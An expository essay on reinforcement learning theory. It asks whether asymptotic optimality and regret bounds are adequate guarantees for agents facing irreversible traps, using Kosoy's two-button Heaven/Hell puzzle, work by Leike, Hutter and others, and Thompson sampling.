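# Are Asymptotic Guarantees the Right Criterion for Advanced AI Agents?

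## What an asymptotic guarantee promises, and what a trap is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent starts without knowing how its surroundings work, so it is bound to act badly for a while. Theorists who want to show that an agent performs well therefore usually prove that, given enough time, it will come to act as well as possible. This is called an asymptotic guarantee. It doesn't require the agent to act well at any particular time. That hardly matters for a program that learns backgammon, since a lost game does little harm and the next one begins at once. It matters more for an agent that can wreck a machine or kill a patient while it is still learning, and for such an agent it is important to know exactly which things the guarantee compares.

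### Agents, environments and value

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number between 0 and 1. The history, written $h_{<t}$, is the record of all earlier steps. An environment is a probability distribution over the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, from the whole history. A fixed policy can still learn, because it can prescribe one behaviour after short histories and another after long ones that carry evidence about the environment.

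Environments in this sense can be odd. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe one that gives the agent no observation and no reward unless it correctly labels the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite". They consider all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including those whose rules change over time. The environments do not restart after a bad outcome.

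The interaction never ends, so plain totals of reward can be infinite. The usual remedy is to give later rewards less weight: a reward $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of a reward now. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, from a given history onward, is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, rescaled:

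$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)\,(r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^2\,r_{t+2}+\cdots)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that could follow the history when the agent uses $\pi$ in $\nu$. The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. The best value any policy can attain from the same history is $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$.

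Discounting also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Its effective horizon is the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry only a small share of the total weight. If that share is one percent, the horizon is 459 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 4,603 steps at $\gamma = 0.999$, whatever the agent's age. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) also allow discount schedules under which the horizon grows with age, observing that people generally become less short-sighted as they grow older. They found that whether agents with asymptotic guarantees exist depends on how the horizon behaves.

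### Optimal in the end

The same paper introduced the two definitions that later work uses. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap $V^* - V^\pi$ shrinks to zero over time in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over all the steps so far shrinks to zero. For stochastic environments, Cohen and colleagues require this convergence with probability 1.

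Their example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each pull pays either 1 or nothing. One arm pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, and the agent observes only the payments. The best policy always pulls the better arm and has value 2/3. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the probability that the agent pulls the better arm to approach 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the fraction of pulls that go to the better arm approach 1.

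Suppose an agent pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the better arm at all other steps. It makes 10 bad pulls in the first thousand steps and 20 in the first million, so the average gap goes to zero and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in this bandit. It is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because each bad pull, however late, lowers value by at least $(1-\gamma)/3$. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that a weakly asymptotically optimal agent can keep making bad mistakes forever. They chose the average deliberately because they believed an agent must be free to make serious errors on a vanishing fraction of steps to learn what its environment is really like.

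Both definitions are hard to meet over a wide class. For the class of all deterministic computable environments, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount schedule, and that under some schedules no policy is even weakly so. Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that these results hold only for policies that never randomize. Cohen and colleagues list an idealized agent called Inq, which explores at random moments and is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment under geometric discounting (the $\gamma^k$ scheme above).

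A small example from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows what an asymptotic guarantee does not require. An agent starts in a state where action $a$ brings reward 1 each time. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves to a second state and receives reward 0 forever, whatever it does. Suppose it takes $b$ on its first move. From the next step on, even the best policy earns nothing, so $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ are both 0 and the gap between them stays 0. The agent therefore meets the strong definition in this environment from the second step.

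This happens because $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ start from the same history. The comparison is with the best that anyone could do from where the agent now stands, and how it came to stand there drops out. In the words of Cohen and colleagues, "an agent in a trap is (finally) acting optimally". Lattimore and Hutter had already remarked in 2011 that an agent could walk into a "hell" state with no exit and still count as optimal, and they suspected that no theory of learning could avoid this where some states have no way back. Leike adds that the criterion gives the agent no incentive to stay out of traps, and that the trouble runs deeper than indifference. An agent that must end up optimal in every environment has to look inside the traps too, in case one of them holds a hidden treasure. (Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem about agents that can be destroyed.)

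### Regret, and a second limit

Regret is the reward that an agent loses, including through past mistakes, compared with a reference policy followed from the beginning, normally the best policy for the true environment. In Kosoy's example, the best policy takes $a$ forever and has value 1. An agent that takes $b$ immediately collects at most one reward, worth $1-\gamma$ after rescaling, so its regret is at least $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses at least 99 percent of the available reward. This agent is therefore asymptotically optimal but does badly on regret.

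The word "asymptotic" also covers two different limits, which are easy to confuse. In asymptotic optimality, $\gamma$ stays fixed and time goes to infinity, so the definition concerns a single agent at later and later points in its life. In Kosoy's setup for studying regret, the starting point stays fixed and $\gamma$ goes to 1. Each higher $\gamma$ belongs to a more far-sighted agent at the start of its life, and any fixed period of learning makes up a smaller share of the whole for that agent. A result of this sort is a bound on regret that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Kosoy's bound, for an agent that can consult an advisor, shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. This is slow, since making the bound ten times smaller requires making $1-\gamma$ ten thousand times smaller.

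A class of environments is learnable if a single learning rule, which may depend on $\gamma$, has regret that goes to zero in every environment of the class as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Leike uses a similar definition without discounting, in which a class is learnable if some algorithm guarantees that total regret over the first $m$ steps grows more slowly than $m$.

The bandit shows why a class without traps can be learnable. Suppose an agent pulls each arm 300 times and then stays forever with the one that gave a reward more often. It loses about 100 rewards during the trial, since each of the 300 pulls of the worse arm loses a third of a reward on average. After rescaling, that is a loss of at most 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and at most 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. There is still a very small chance that the worse arm gave a reward more often during the trial and that the agent stays with it.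 The learning rule can make this chance go to zero too by lengthening the trial as $\gamma$ rises, but more slowly than the horizon grows. Regret then goes to zero whichever arm is better.

Yet for any given $\gamma$ this agent is not asymptotically optimal, even weakly, because the definition requires success with probability 1 and the agent has a tiny positive probability of settling on the wrong arm permanently. So an agent can have almost no regret without being asymptotically optimal, and another can be asymptotically optimal even after ruining everything on its first move. When a learning algorithm is said to "converge to optimal behaviour", readers need to know which of these claims its designers proved.

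Taking $\gamma$ toward 1 also gives late mistakes more weight. Suppose an agent in Kosoy's two-state environment collects its reward for 1,000 steps and then takes $b$. Judged from the start, the loss is about 0.00004 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 0.9 at $\gamma = 0.9999$. With a lower $\gamma$, a catastrophe can have almost no effect on measured performance simply because it happens late.

### Traps, and how most theory avoids them

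A trap is a situation after which the agent can never regain a substantial part of the value that was within its reach. The word also refers to the action that leads there. Kosoy's formal version uses the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An ordinary mistake loses a roughly fixed number of rewards. For example, a detour that forfeits 50 rewards has a rescaled loss of about $50(1-\gamma)$, which vanishes in the limit. An action enters a trap if its rescaled loss does not vanish.

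What counts as recovery therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If getting out of a hole takes 10,000 steps without reward, the agent keeps almost none of the value beyond it at $\gamma = 0.99$, but about 99 percent at $\gamma = 0.999999$. Leike's definition of a recoverable environment also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. He compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst policy up to time $t$ and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the values they can still obtain from time $t$ onward goes to zero as $t$ grows.

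Most theory works with a simpler condition. It models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state and the odds of the next state depend only on that state and the action. It then assumes ergodicity, which here means that the agent can get from every state to every other. Leike, however, reserves "ergodic" for the stronger case in which the agent gets everywhere under any policy, and uses "weakly communicating" where some suitable policy is enough. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word to mean that the average reward along one endless run equals the average across many parallel runs.

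One of their examples shows both properties failing at once. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. It can take a direct route of 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1 percent chance on each trip that someone destroys it, or a safe route of 20 steps. The direct route earns an average of about 89 points per trip, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always goes through the crowd lasts about 100 trips on average and earns about 8,900 points in total. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. Once the first robot is destroyed, no policy would earn it anything, so by the standard of asymptotic optimality it is doing as well as possible.

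There are good mathematical reasons for assuming such cases away. Kosoy points out that without further assumptions, vanishing regret is impossible even for some classes of just two environments. Many algorithms also rely on visiting every state repeatedly, and their guarantees depend on how easy it is to move between states. Leike cites a standard bound on regret after $t$ steps that grows roughly as $dS\sqrt{At}$, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, and $d$ the average number of steps needed to get from one state to another. If a state with no exit is added, $d$ becomes infinite and the bound no longer limits regret.

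The other common device is the reset. In episodic learning, theorists divide time into episodes, and either the environment returns to its starting state after each one or the regret measure takes the results of earlier episodes as given. In an Atari game, for example, an agent that loses starts again from the beginning, so, as Leike remarks, it has no strong reason to be careful. Kosoy concludes that algorithms whose regret vanishes in this lenient sense, over sufficiently general classes, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

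Whether this idealization is harmless depends on where the agent learns. If designers can train it in a faithful simulation, it can crash a thousand spacecraft without doing any damage. Kosoy worries about tasks such as surgery or rescue, where a simulation may leave out physical details that matter. Cohen and colleagues go further and suggest that the ergodicity assumption may have led research on safe exploration "entirely astray". They compare it with the assumption that measurement noise follows a bell curve. Algorithms built on the bell curve often fail only slightly when real noise departs from it, whereas an algorithm built on ergodicity may fail catastrophically in a world with traps, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe. That seems right to me about applying theory in practice, though their own negative results also explain why theorists make the assumption, since they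 can prove much less without it.

### What to ask of an agent that gets one chance

An agent that cannot rule out traps has to start with some knowledge. A prior is the set of weights an agent gives to possible environments before seeing any evidence. A Bayes-optimal agent updates these weights on what it observes and maximizes expected value averaged over them. It can weigh the risk of a trap before it acts, but its decisions are only as good as its prior. AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers every computable environment, can still stop exploring too early.

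This dependence on the prior is the main reason Leike defends asymptotic optimality despite the traps. In fully general environments, vanishing regret is impossible, and what counts as Bayes-optimal depends on the prior. Asymptotic optimality is the only criterion he finds that is objective, nontrivial, and achievable by some agent. He acknowledges that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to it, so an agent can be arbitrarily lazy for arbitrarily long. He would prefer finite-time guarantees, but they are impossible in this general setting without additional assumptions.

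The theory of regret doesn't supply an answer either. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls traps a big open question for both classical theory and infra-Bayesianism, a variant that works with sets of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. Neither has a good model of what an agent should do when its environment might contain a trap. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) instead aims to minimize the overall chance of catastrophe.

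One reading of these results is that asymptotic guarantees mislead people about safety, since an agent can satisfy them even after it has ruined everything. Another is that they are the clearest available statement of a real conflict, because an agent that insists on learning everything must eventually try something it cannot undo. The disagreement matters most when someone faces a single decision with very high stakes. Is an asymptotic guarantee useful to that person, and if not, what would a guarantee for that one decision have to include?

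## A choice between two untested buttons, one of them ruinous

Vanessa Kosoy is working towards a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which she hopes to use to prove whether a given AI design is safe. She calls the programme her learning-theoretic agenda because she states its goals in terms of learning theory, mostly as bounds on regret. When she set it out in 2018, a critic questioned whether such bounds were the right goal. Kosoy held that theorists must assume something about the environment, since no algorithm can do well in every environment. The critic was willing to assume, for example, that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, but not that an agent can always recover from its mistakes.

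Kosoy replied with a puzzle. A panel has two buttons, A and B. One sends you to Heaven and the other to Hell, and you can only find out which is which by pressing one. If you haven't pressed a button within a minute, you go to Hell anyway. She asked what sort of assumption would rule this out. Uniform laws of physics don't, since they are compatible with either wiring.

The time limit matters because it makes Hell certain if the agent does nothing, whereas pressing a button only risks Hell. Without the limit, the agent could leave the panel alone, as people can with many real decisions.

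### The panel in numbers

The minute counts as one time step. Heaven brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and Hell brings a reward of 0. After rescaling, Heaven has value 1 and Hell has value 0, whatever the discount factor. There are two possible environments. In X, button A leads to Heaven, and in Y, button B does.

Suppose an agent presses A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. It has observed nothing that differs between X and Y, so $p$ is the same in both. In X the best policy has value 1 and the agent's policy has value $p$, so its regret is $1-p$. In Y its regret is $p$. The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger one is at least 1/2. Letting the time run out with probability $q$ raises the sum to $1+q$.

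The discount factor has dropped out of the calculation, which doesn't happen with the two-armed bandit. With the bandit, a long enough future makes up for the reward lost by trying both levers. With the panel, a longer future only means a longer stay in Heaven or Hell. If the panel reset after each press and kept its wiring, the first press would reveal which button was which, and the agent would need to lose at most one of a thousand rounds.

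If a class containing both X and Y were learnable, one rule's regret would approach 0 in both worlds as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This is impossible because its regrets in the two worlds always add up to at least 1. Each world alone forms a learnable class, since in X, for example, an agent that always presses A has no regret. Kosoy concluded that a theory built on learnability must exclude at least one of the two worlds, and both if it treats the buttons alike.

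Asymptotic optimality rules out no policy here, even though a wrong move is fatal. Once the agent is in Heaven or Hell, nothing it does changes its reward, so every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in both worlds, including letting the minute run out. Over wide classes of environments, however, the criterion is so demanding that no computer could run even the weakly optimal agent that Lattimore and Hutter found for some discount schedules.

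A Bayes-optimal agent does have a reason to choose one button over the other. If its prior gives X a weight of $w$, pressing A has an expected value of $w$ and pressing B has an expected value of $1-w$, so it presses whichever button is more likely to lead to Heaven. With a weight of 0.9 on X, the expected value is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so the agent presses A.

| Policy | Regret in X | Regret in Y | Expected value | Asymptotically optimal in both worlds? |
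|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Press B | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Let the minute run out | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Tossing the coin minimizes worst-case regret. Someone who trusts the weights should instead press A and accept a worst-case regret of 1, the largest possible. If the weights are roughly accurate, tossing the coin raises the chance of Hell from 10 percent to 50 percent in order to lower the worst-case regret. That is hard to recommend to anyone who has real evidence about the buttons. But the case for pressing A depends on the 0.9, so it is weak if that number was chosen without evidence.

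### From two buttons to every computable world

The puzzle also proves that the class of all computable environments is unlearnable, even for a universal agent. A few lines of code could simulate either world, so X and Y both belong to this class. A rule that learned the whole class would have to learn both X and Y, and no rule can do that. The proof holds no matter how clever the agent is or how much computing power it has.

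In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a report on the state of her programme, Kosoy gives essentially this argument, with two actions that each lead to an inescapable state with a different reward. She uses it to explain why AIXI has no regret bound over the computable environments, even though it is Bayes-optimal.

Traps don't always make a class unlearnable. The two-button panel is unlearnable because the agent can find out which world it is in only by taking an irreversible step. Suppose a third button lights a green lamp in X and a red one in Y, takes one time step and does no harm. The agent can now press it, read the lamp and then go to Heaven. Its regret is at most $1-\gamma$, which vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, although Hell is as permanent as before. Kosoy has noted that some priors with traps are learnable because the agent can learn enough about the irreversible steps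 by studying its surroundings in a predictably safe way, and that people often do this.

Other agents are a more realistic source of irreversibility because, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out, they have memories. If an agent can't erase what another remembers, it can't fully undo anything it does to that other agent, and if it can erase memories, the standard theory has a different problem. An agent that cheats a trading partner to find out whether the partner tolerates cheating may lose the partner by doing so.

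### A coin inside the panel

Kosoy added a variation that makes the notion of a trap look less solid. In it, a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to Heaven. There is then one possible environment instead of two, and in it each button leads to Heaven with probability 1/2. Pressing either button achieves the best possible value, 1/2, so regret is zero and neither button is a trap.

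The coin changes little for the agent that has to press a button, since an agent with equal weights on X and Y also had an even chance of Hell in the original puzzle. But regret there compares the agent with someone who knows the wiring, whereas in the version with the coin it compares the agent with someone who knows that there is a coin but not how it landed.

The average of regret over the prior, which theorists call Bayesian regret, brings this out. For a prior $\zeta$ it is

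$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu\sim\zeta}\left[V_\nu^*-V_\nu^\pi\right]$$

with all values taken from the start. The first term doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so the policy that minimizes Bayesian regret is also the one that maximizes expected value. The size of the minimum is another matter. With equal weights on X and Y, the first term is 1 and the second is 1/2, so even the best policy has a Bayesian regret of 1/2. Merged into a single environment, the same uncertainty leaves a first term of 1/2 and a Bayesian regret of 0. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the uncertainty between hypotheses as epistemic and the randomness within each of them as aleatoric. The first is a gap in the agent's knowledge and the second is chance in the world, and only the first contributes to the minimum.

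Traps can still exist after the twist. If the coin favours A nine times out of ten, pressing A has value 0.9 and pressing B has value 0.1, so B is a trap in the ordinary sense. But the class containing only this merged environment is learnable, and an agent that presses A has no regret in it, even though it goes to Hell one time in ten.

Regret is a weaker measure of safety because anyone can turn an unlearnable set of hypotheses into a learnable one by treating the uncertainty as part of the world, without changing the agent's behavior. For example, a coin that landed before the agent arrived and now lies under the panel can be modeled as a difference between two hypotheses or as chance within a single one. A regret bound is therefore of little use to readers unless they know which uncertainty was assigned to the hypotheses and which to the world.

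There may be a principled way to draw the line. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* approaches it through a different puzzle. An agent earns reward only after typing a secret string of binary digits into a terminal, and it has to start over after each wrong attempt. There are no traps, and a description of the terminal is only slightly longer than the password. Yet a 20-digit password has about a million possibilities, and trying them one by one takes about ten million keystrokes on average. A regret bound that grew only modestly with the length of the description would therefore be false. In Kosoy's view, the password is random information that can be found only by brute force, and the theory should treat it as randomness in the environment.

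Kosoy borrows an idea from algorithmic statistics to separate structure from randomness. One can represent a string of data as the output of a program run on some input. Among the representations that compress the string almost as far as possible, the one with the shortest program holds the structure in the program and the random remainder in the input. For the terminal, the program would describe how passwords work and the input would be the password itself. She hopes for regret bounds that count the two parts separately.

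The panel's wiring looks like a one-digit password that the agent has one attempt to guess. If the theory treats the wiring as chance too, the agent's regret becomes zero. That may well be the right account of learning, since no learner could have done better, but the person at the panel still faces an even chance of Hell. A safety guarantee has to include what nobody could have learned, even if a theory of learning can set it aside.

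### Should an agent aim for a guarantee in every world?

The critic responded to the puzzle by ruling out neither world and dropping asymptotic optimality. The agent should instead maximize expected utility under a fixed prior, much as AIXI does, and need not be optimal across any broad class of environments. The critic accepted limit results for bounded optimization problems, but not as a basis for decisions that steer a whole civilization. The critic also doubted that an asymptotically optimal agent could be useful and still have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes.

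This advice is more helpful to the panel because they can use it to choose a button. But the whole difficulty now lies in the prior, as the critic partly acknowledged by calling the right prior hard to specify. A universal prior gives shorter programs more weight, but the programs for X and Y are mirror images, so which one is shorter depends on little more than the programming language. The critic thought learning theory might help people choose a prior, or find some other method that works well in the actual world, but did not expect it to produce an algorithm fit to make big decisions.

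Kosoy's main objection was that a definition of intelligence should explain why intelligence works. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over an ensemble of imagined worlds, but people who worry that a hostile AI might kill them are worried about how effective it is in the one world they live in. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some guarantee that holds for each world separately.

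The critic replied that luck need not be involved. Evolution tries many simple priors and keeps those that work, so it may produce an animal whose prior suits this world without producing one that would succeed in nearly all worlds. But the critic conceded that we still need to explain why any simple prior does well in this universe, and that Bayesian theory doesn't explain this for agents with limited computing power.

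The concession seems right, but it doesn't support the guarantee. Simple priors might work because of a fact about this universe, such as the regularity of its physics, rather than because of a theorem about every member of some class. The success of human intelligence in new surroundings also isn't much evidence about traps, since the people who designed rockets could learn from many failed launches. Success with berries, code and rockets is evidence that knowledge carries over from one task to another, but the panel has no earlier task for knowledge to carry over from.

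The same 2023 report contains a better argument for guarantees of this kind, one that doesn't depend on evolution. Kosoy proposes that an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. A regret bound then shows which facts an agent can learn and how much experience it needs. Designers who expect an AI to learn human values have to know whether it will have enough information to do so in a practical amount of time, and they can't find this out from an average over imagined worlds. The critic's proposal doesn't meet this need. But designers can use regret bounds to find out what an agent can learn without also using them to decide what it should do when it can't learn something in time.

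Kosoy also defended a degree of optimism. The scientists who first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably knew too little physics to be sure that they would not destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. A Bayesian agent without such optimism may refuse forever to try something harmless. Kosoy suspected that this optimism is part of what people mean by rationality, and that it has a good record. The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if an experiment had destroyed the world, nobody would be left to observe the failure. Kosoy did not take the record as a reason to ignore existential risks.

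She sketched a way to build optimism into the prior. Two players cooperate to minimize regret, one by picking an environment and the other by picking a policy. The environments that the first player tends to pick in equilibrium, adjusted for their simplicity, become the agent's prior.

On the panel, this is a coordination game. Regret is zero if the first player picks X and the second presses A, or if the first picks Y and the second presses B. Ignoring the small random deviations that Kosoy allows, both pairs are equilibria, and there is a third in which both players choose at random with equal odds. In the first two, the agent becomes confident, without any evidence, that the button it means to press is the safe one. In the third, it is as unsure which button is safe as it was at the start. The panel supports the critic's objection that the general idea is a hack, because such an agent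 would expect the world to be kind in some magical way and not in the specific ways that its knowledge supports.

### The difficulty of computing the best gamble

Kosoy also objected to Bayes-optimality on practical grounds. She considered a weaker requirement, that an agent's expected value come arbitrarily close to that of the Bayes-optimal agent as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This is easy to meet for the panel. She suspected that, in general, agents could meet it with feasible computation only when the environments were learnable, though she said in 2018 that she had no proof.

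Her example of a feasible method was posterior sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then updates its beliefs and draws again. It never has to plan for several possible environments at once. Without traps, this method approaches Bayes-optimality, since early mistakes do little harm and the evidence soon favours the true environment.

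Sampling goes wrong when there are traps. If the agent gives X a weight of 0.9, it draws X nine times out of ten and presses A; otherwise it draws Y and presses B. Its chance of Heaven is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, compared with 0.9 for an agent that simply presses A. Increasing $\gamma$ does not close this gap of 0.08.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) makes a firmer claim, that even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard when the environment may contain irreversible transitions. A fast general method for approximating it would therefore also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The result holds even when there are only a few hypotheses, each with few states and no randomness.

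The order of an agent's experiments matters much more when some mistakes are irreversible. An agent that can reverse every mistake can try things in almost any order and still learn the truth eventually. Otherwise, one experiment may show that another is safe, or may be ruinous under a hypothesis that a third experiment could rule out first. The agent then has to compare whole sequences of experiments, and even ten experiments can be ordered in more than three million ways.

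This objection to the critic doesn't apply to the panel, where the agent only has to compare two numbers. A standard can also be right even if it is hard to meet. Nobody can compute perfect play in chess, but players still judge moves by whether they win. And a hardness result concerns the worst cases, so good approximations may still exist. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists finding them as a research direction, along with determining whether the problem is even harder than NP-hardness implies.

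Kosoy has written that even checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. A designer who prefers regret bounds because Bayes-optimality is intractable may therefore be unable to find out whether the bound applies.

The argument does succeed against a looser version of the critic's proposal, "Give the agent a sensible prior and let it maximize expected utility." Any real system will only approximate that ideal, and as the example of posterior sampling shows, an approximation that is excellent in forgiving environments can be distinctly worse when there is a trap. So anyone who relies on expected utility for a high-stakes choice needs some evidence of how well the system approximates it in that particular choice.

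### Which limit, and what it leaves out

Kosoy's remaining reply was about the word "asymptotic". She agreed with the critic that a limit in time was the wrong limit to take, and pointed out that she took hers in the discount factor.

This answers part of the criticism. On the panel, every policy passes a test based on a limit in time, while a test based on a limit in the discount factor correctly shows that no policy is good enough in both worlds. Kosoy's limit is therefore useful for detecting this kind of problem, but knowing that a class is unlearnable doesn't help anyone choose between A and B, so the agent still needs some other rule for acting.

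The limit also raised a question about what should count as a trap. The critic pointed out that, by the second law of thermodynamics, the universe can't return from high entropy to low. If a trap is a set of states with no way out, then every world that obeys the law contains one. Kosoy replied that an action is a trap if it loses long-term value, whether or not the state it leads to has an exit. The heat death of the universe may be a state that nobody can leave, but if nobody can avoid it either, no action is a trap for leading there. By the same reasoning, if both buttons led to Hell, neither would be a trap.

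She added that real decisions require moving from the limit to a fixed discount factor, much as computer scientists first study how running time grows and then turn to particular inputs. With a fixed discount factor, a trap becomes a matter of degree, so a guarantee for a real decision would have to state how large a loss it covers and over what horizon, both of which the limit leaves open.

### Kosoy's later view of traps

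After the exchange, Kosoy moved closer to the critic on one important point. In later notes she wrote that a prior with traps is in general unlearnable, and that approximating Bayes-optimality is the only obvious natural requirement for such a prior. Her central question became which approximations are both natural and tractable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* goes further and attributes the problem of traps to the way theorists usually define their guarantees, not to the agent. Kosoy still wants guarantees that hold for each world separately, but she no longer expects the usual regret bound to provide them where there are traps.

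One of the ways forward the report describes is an agent that can run programs and observe their output, and so learn about computation as it learns about the world. Running most programs does no irreversible harm, so the agent can experiment with them freely and use what it learns to plan better in the outside world, where it has to be more careful. This addresses how much computation it takes to find a good policy. It wouldn't help the agent choose a button on the panel, since even with unlimited time to think it would have no information about the wiring.

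Another approach, which Kosoy calls the expanding safety envelope, starts from actions the designers already know to be safe. By exploring these, the agent may discover that other actions are safe, explore those in turn, and so on. The benchmark for the guarantee is the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent could have discovered this way. This is a lower standard than the best policy for the true environment, and an agent could meet it without gambling. With the lamp button on the panel, the agent would press it, learn which of the other two was safe, and go to Heaven. Kosoy acknowledges that with a rich prior the agent can discover safe actions only approximately, and that variants that sometimes take risks probably can't achieve optimality.

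The method needs at least one known safe action in every situation that the agent reaches by safe actions. The original panel has none, since even waiting leads to Hell. Kosoy's earlier work on delegation avoids this problem by adding a human advisor who knows which actions to avoid, but someone must have learned this without pressing the wrong button.

Work on the agenda continues. The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* links to lectures from October 2025 and a call for applicants to Kosoy's mentorship programme from January 2026. Kosoy has posted newer papers, including one on robust online decision making and one on what she calls ambiguous online learning, in which a learner may offer several predictions at once. Both belong to online learning, where theorists judge each choice given the history so far and don't ask the learner to plan ahead. The learner can make mistakes, but theorists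 don't count the opportunities it loses as a result.

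## An exploring agent in a world where mistakes can be undone

The two-button panel gives an agent no chance to learn by experiment. In most situations a mistake loses some reward but not all of it, and the case for limit results is strongest there. An agent can try things until it knows how to act well, and under suitable conditions the rewards it lost while learning become a negligible share of the total. Thompson sampling, another name for the posterior sampling that does badly on the panel, achieves this in a very wide range of environments.

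### Acting on one guess at a time

Thompson proposed the method for bandits in 1933. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studied a version for any countable list of environments that includes the true one with positive prior weight. As on the panel, the agent draws one environment according to its current weights, follows the best policy for it, then updates the weights and draws again. In this version it follows each policy for one effective horizon.

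The agent sticks with each guess for a whole effective horizon because some discoveries take that long. Leike describes environments in which an agent must repeat an unrewarding action for that long before it can tell whether something better has become available. The horizon also lengthens slowly, because the share of future reward that the agent may ignore shrinks over its life. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon grows from 459 steps to 688 as that share falls from 1% to 0.1%.

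Suppose that one lever always gives a reward of 1/2, and that a second, untested lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent gives the good version of the second lever a weight of 5 percent. On most draws it samples the bad version, so it pulls the familiar lever and learns nothing. But each draw has a 5 percent chance of sending it to the second lever, and after 60 draws the chance that it still hasn't tried that lever is below 5 percent. A single pull shows which version is real. A Bayes-optimal agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ would never try the second lever, because doing so raises its expected discounted reward only if the weight exceeds 9 percent.

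Leike explains the general case in much the same way. If the agent draws an environment that overstates the available rewards, it receives less than predicted, which is evidence against that environment. If it draws one that understates them, it may learn nothing, because the rewards from the policy it then follows can match the low prediction. But the weight of the true environment never fades to zero, so the agent keeps drawing environments whose best policies work well in reality, and the resulting rewards refute the pessimistic environments.

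This argument is easy to make rigorous when environments are deterministic. When they are random, a disappointing run may just be bad luck, so the proof needs a different argument. After enough evidence, the environments that still have weight assign almost the same probabilities to what the sampler will see next. The probability that the sampler will next follow the best policy for any given one of them doesn't shrink to zero. If two of these environments gave different results for such a policy, they would also give different predictions for what the sampler will see. They must therefore give nearly the same results for each of these policies, so a policy that is best for one of them is nearly best for the true environment too.

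### Optimality in the mean

Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between $V^*$ and the sampler's value goes to zero in every environment on the list. They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. Neither this property nor weak asymptotic optimality implies the other. Optimality in mean lets the agent make bad mistakes forever as long as the probability of one at step $t$ goes to zero, while weak optimality limits the share of time the agent spends making them. Leike and colleagues left open whether the sampler is also weakly optimal.

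We can also state the result in terms of probability. For any tolerance, say 0.01, and any small probability, say one in a thousand, there is a time after which the chance that the sampler's value falls short of the best by more than the tolerance is below that probability. The theorem gives no way to find out when that time comes, and Leike and colleagues think definite convergence rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

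The sampler is not strongly optimal. Suppose a room pays 1/2 per step and a passage may lead to a better reward. In one environment the passage never opens, and in the others it opens at step 1, step 2, step 3 and so on. The passage might still open later no matter how often the agent has found it closed, so the agent goes back to check infinitely often. Each visit, however late, puts the agent's value at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$ below the optimal value, or 0.045 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

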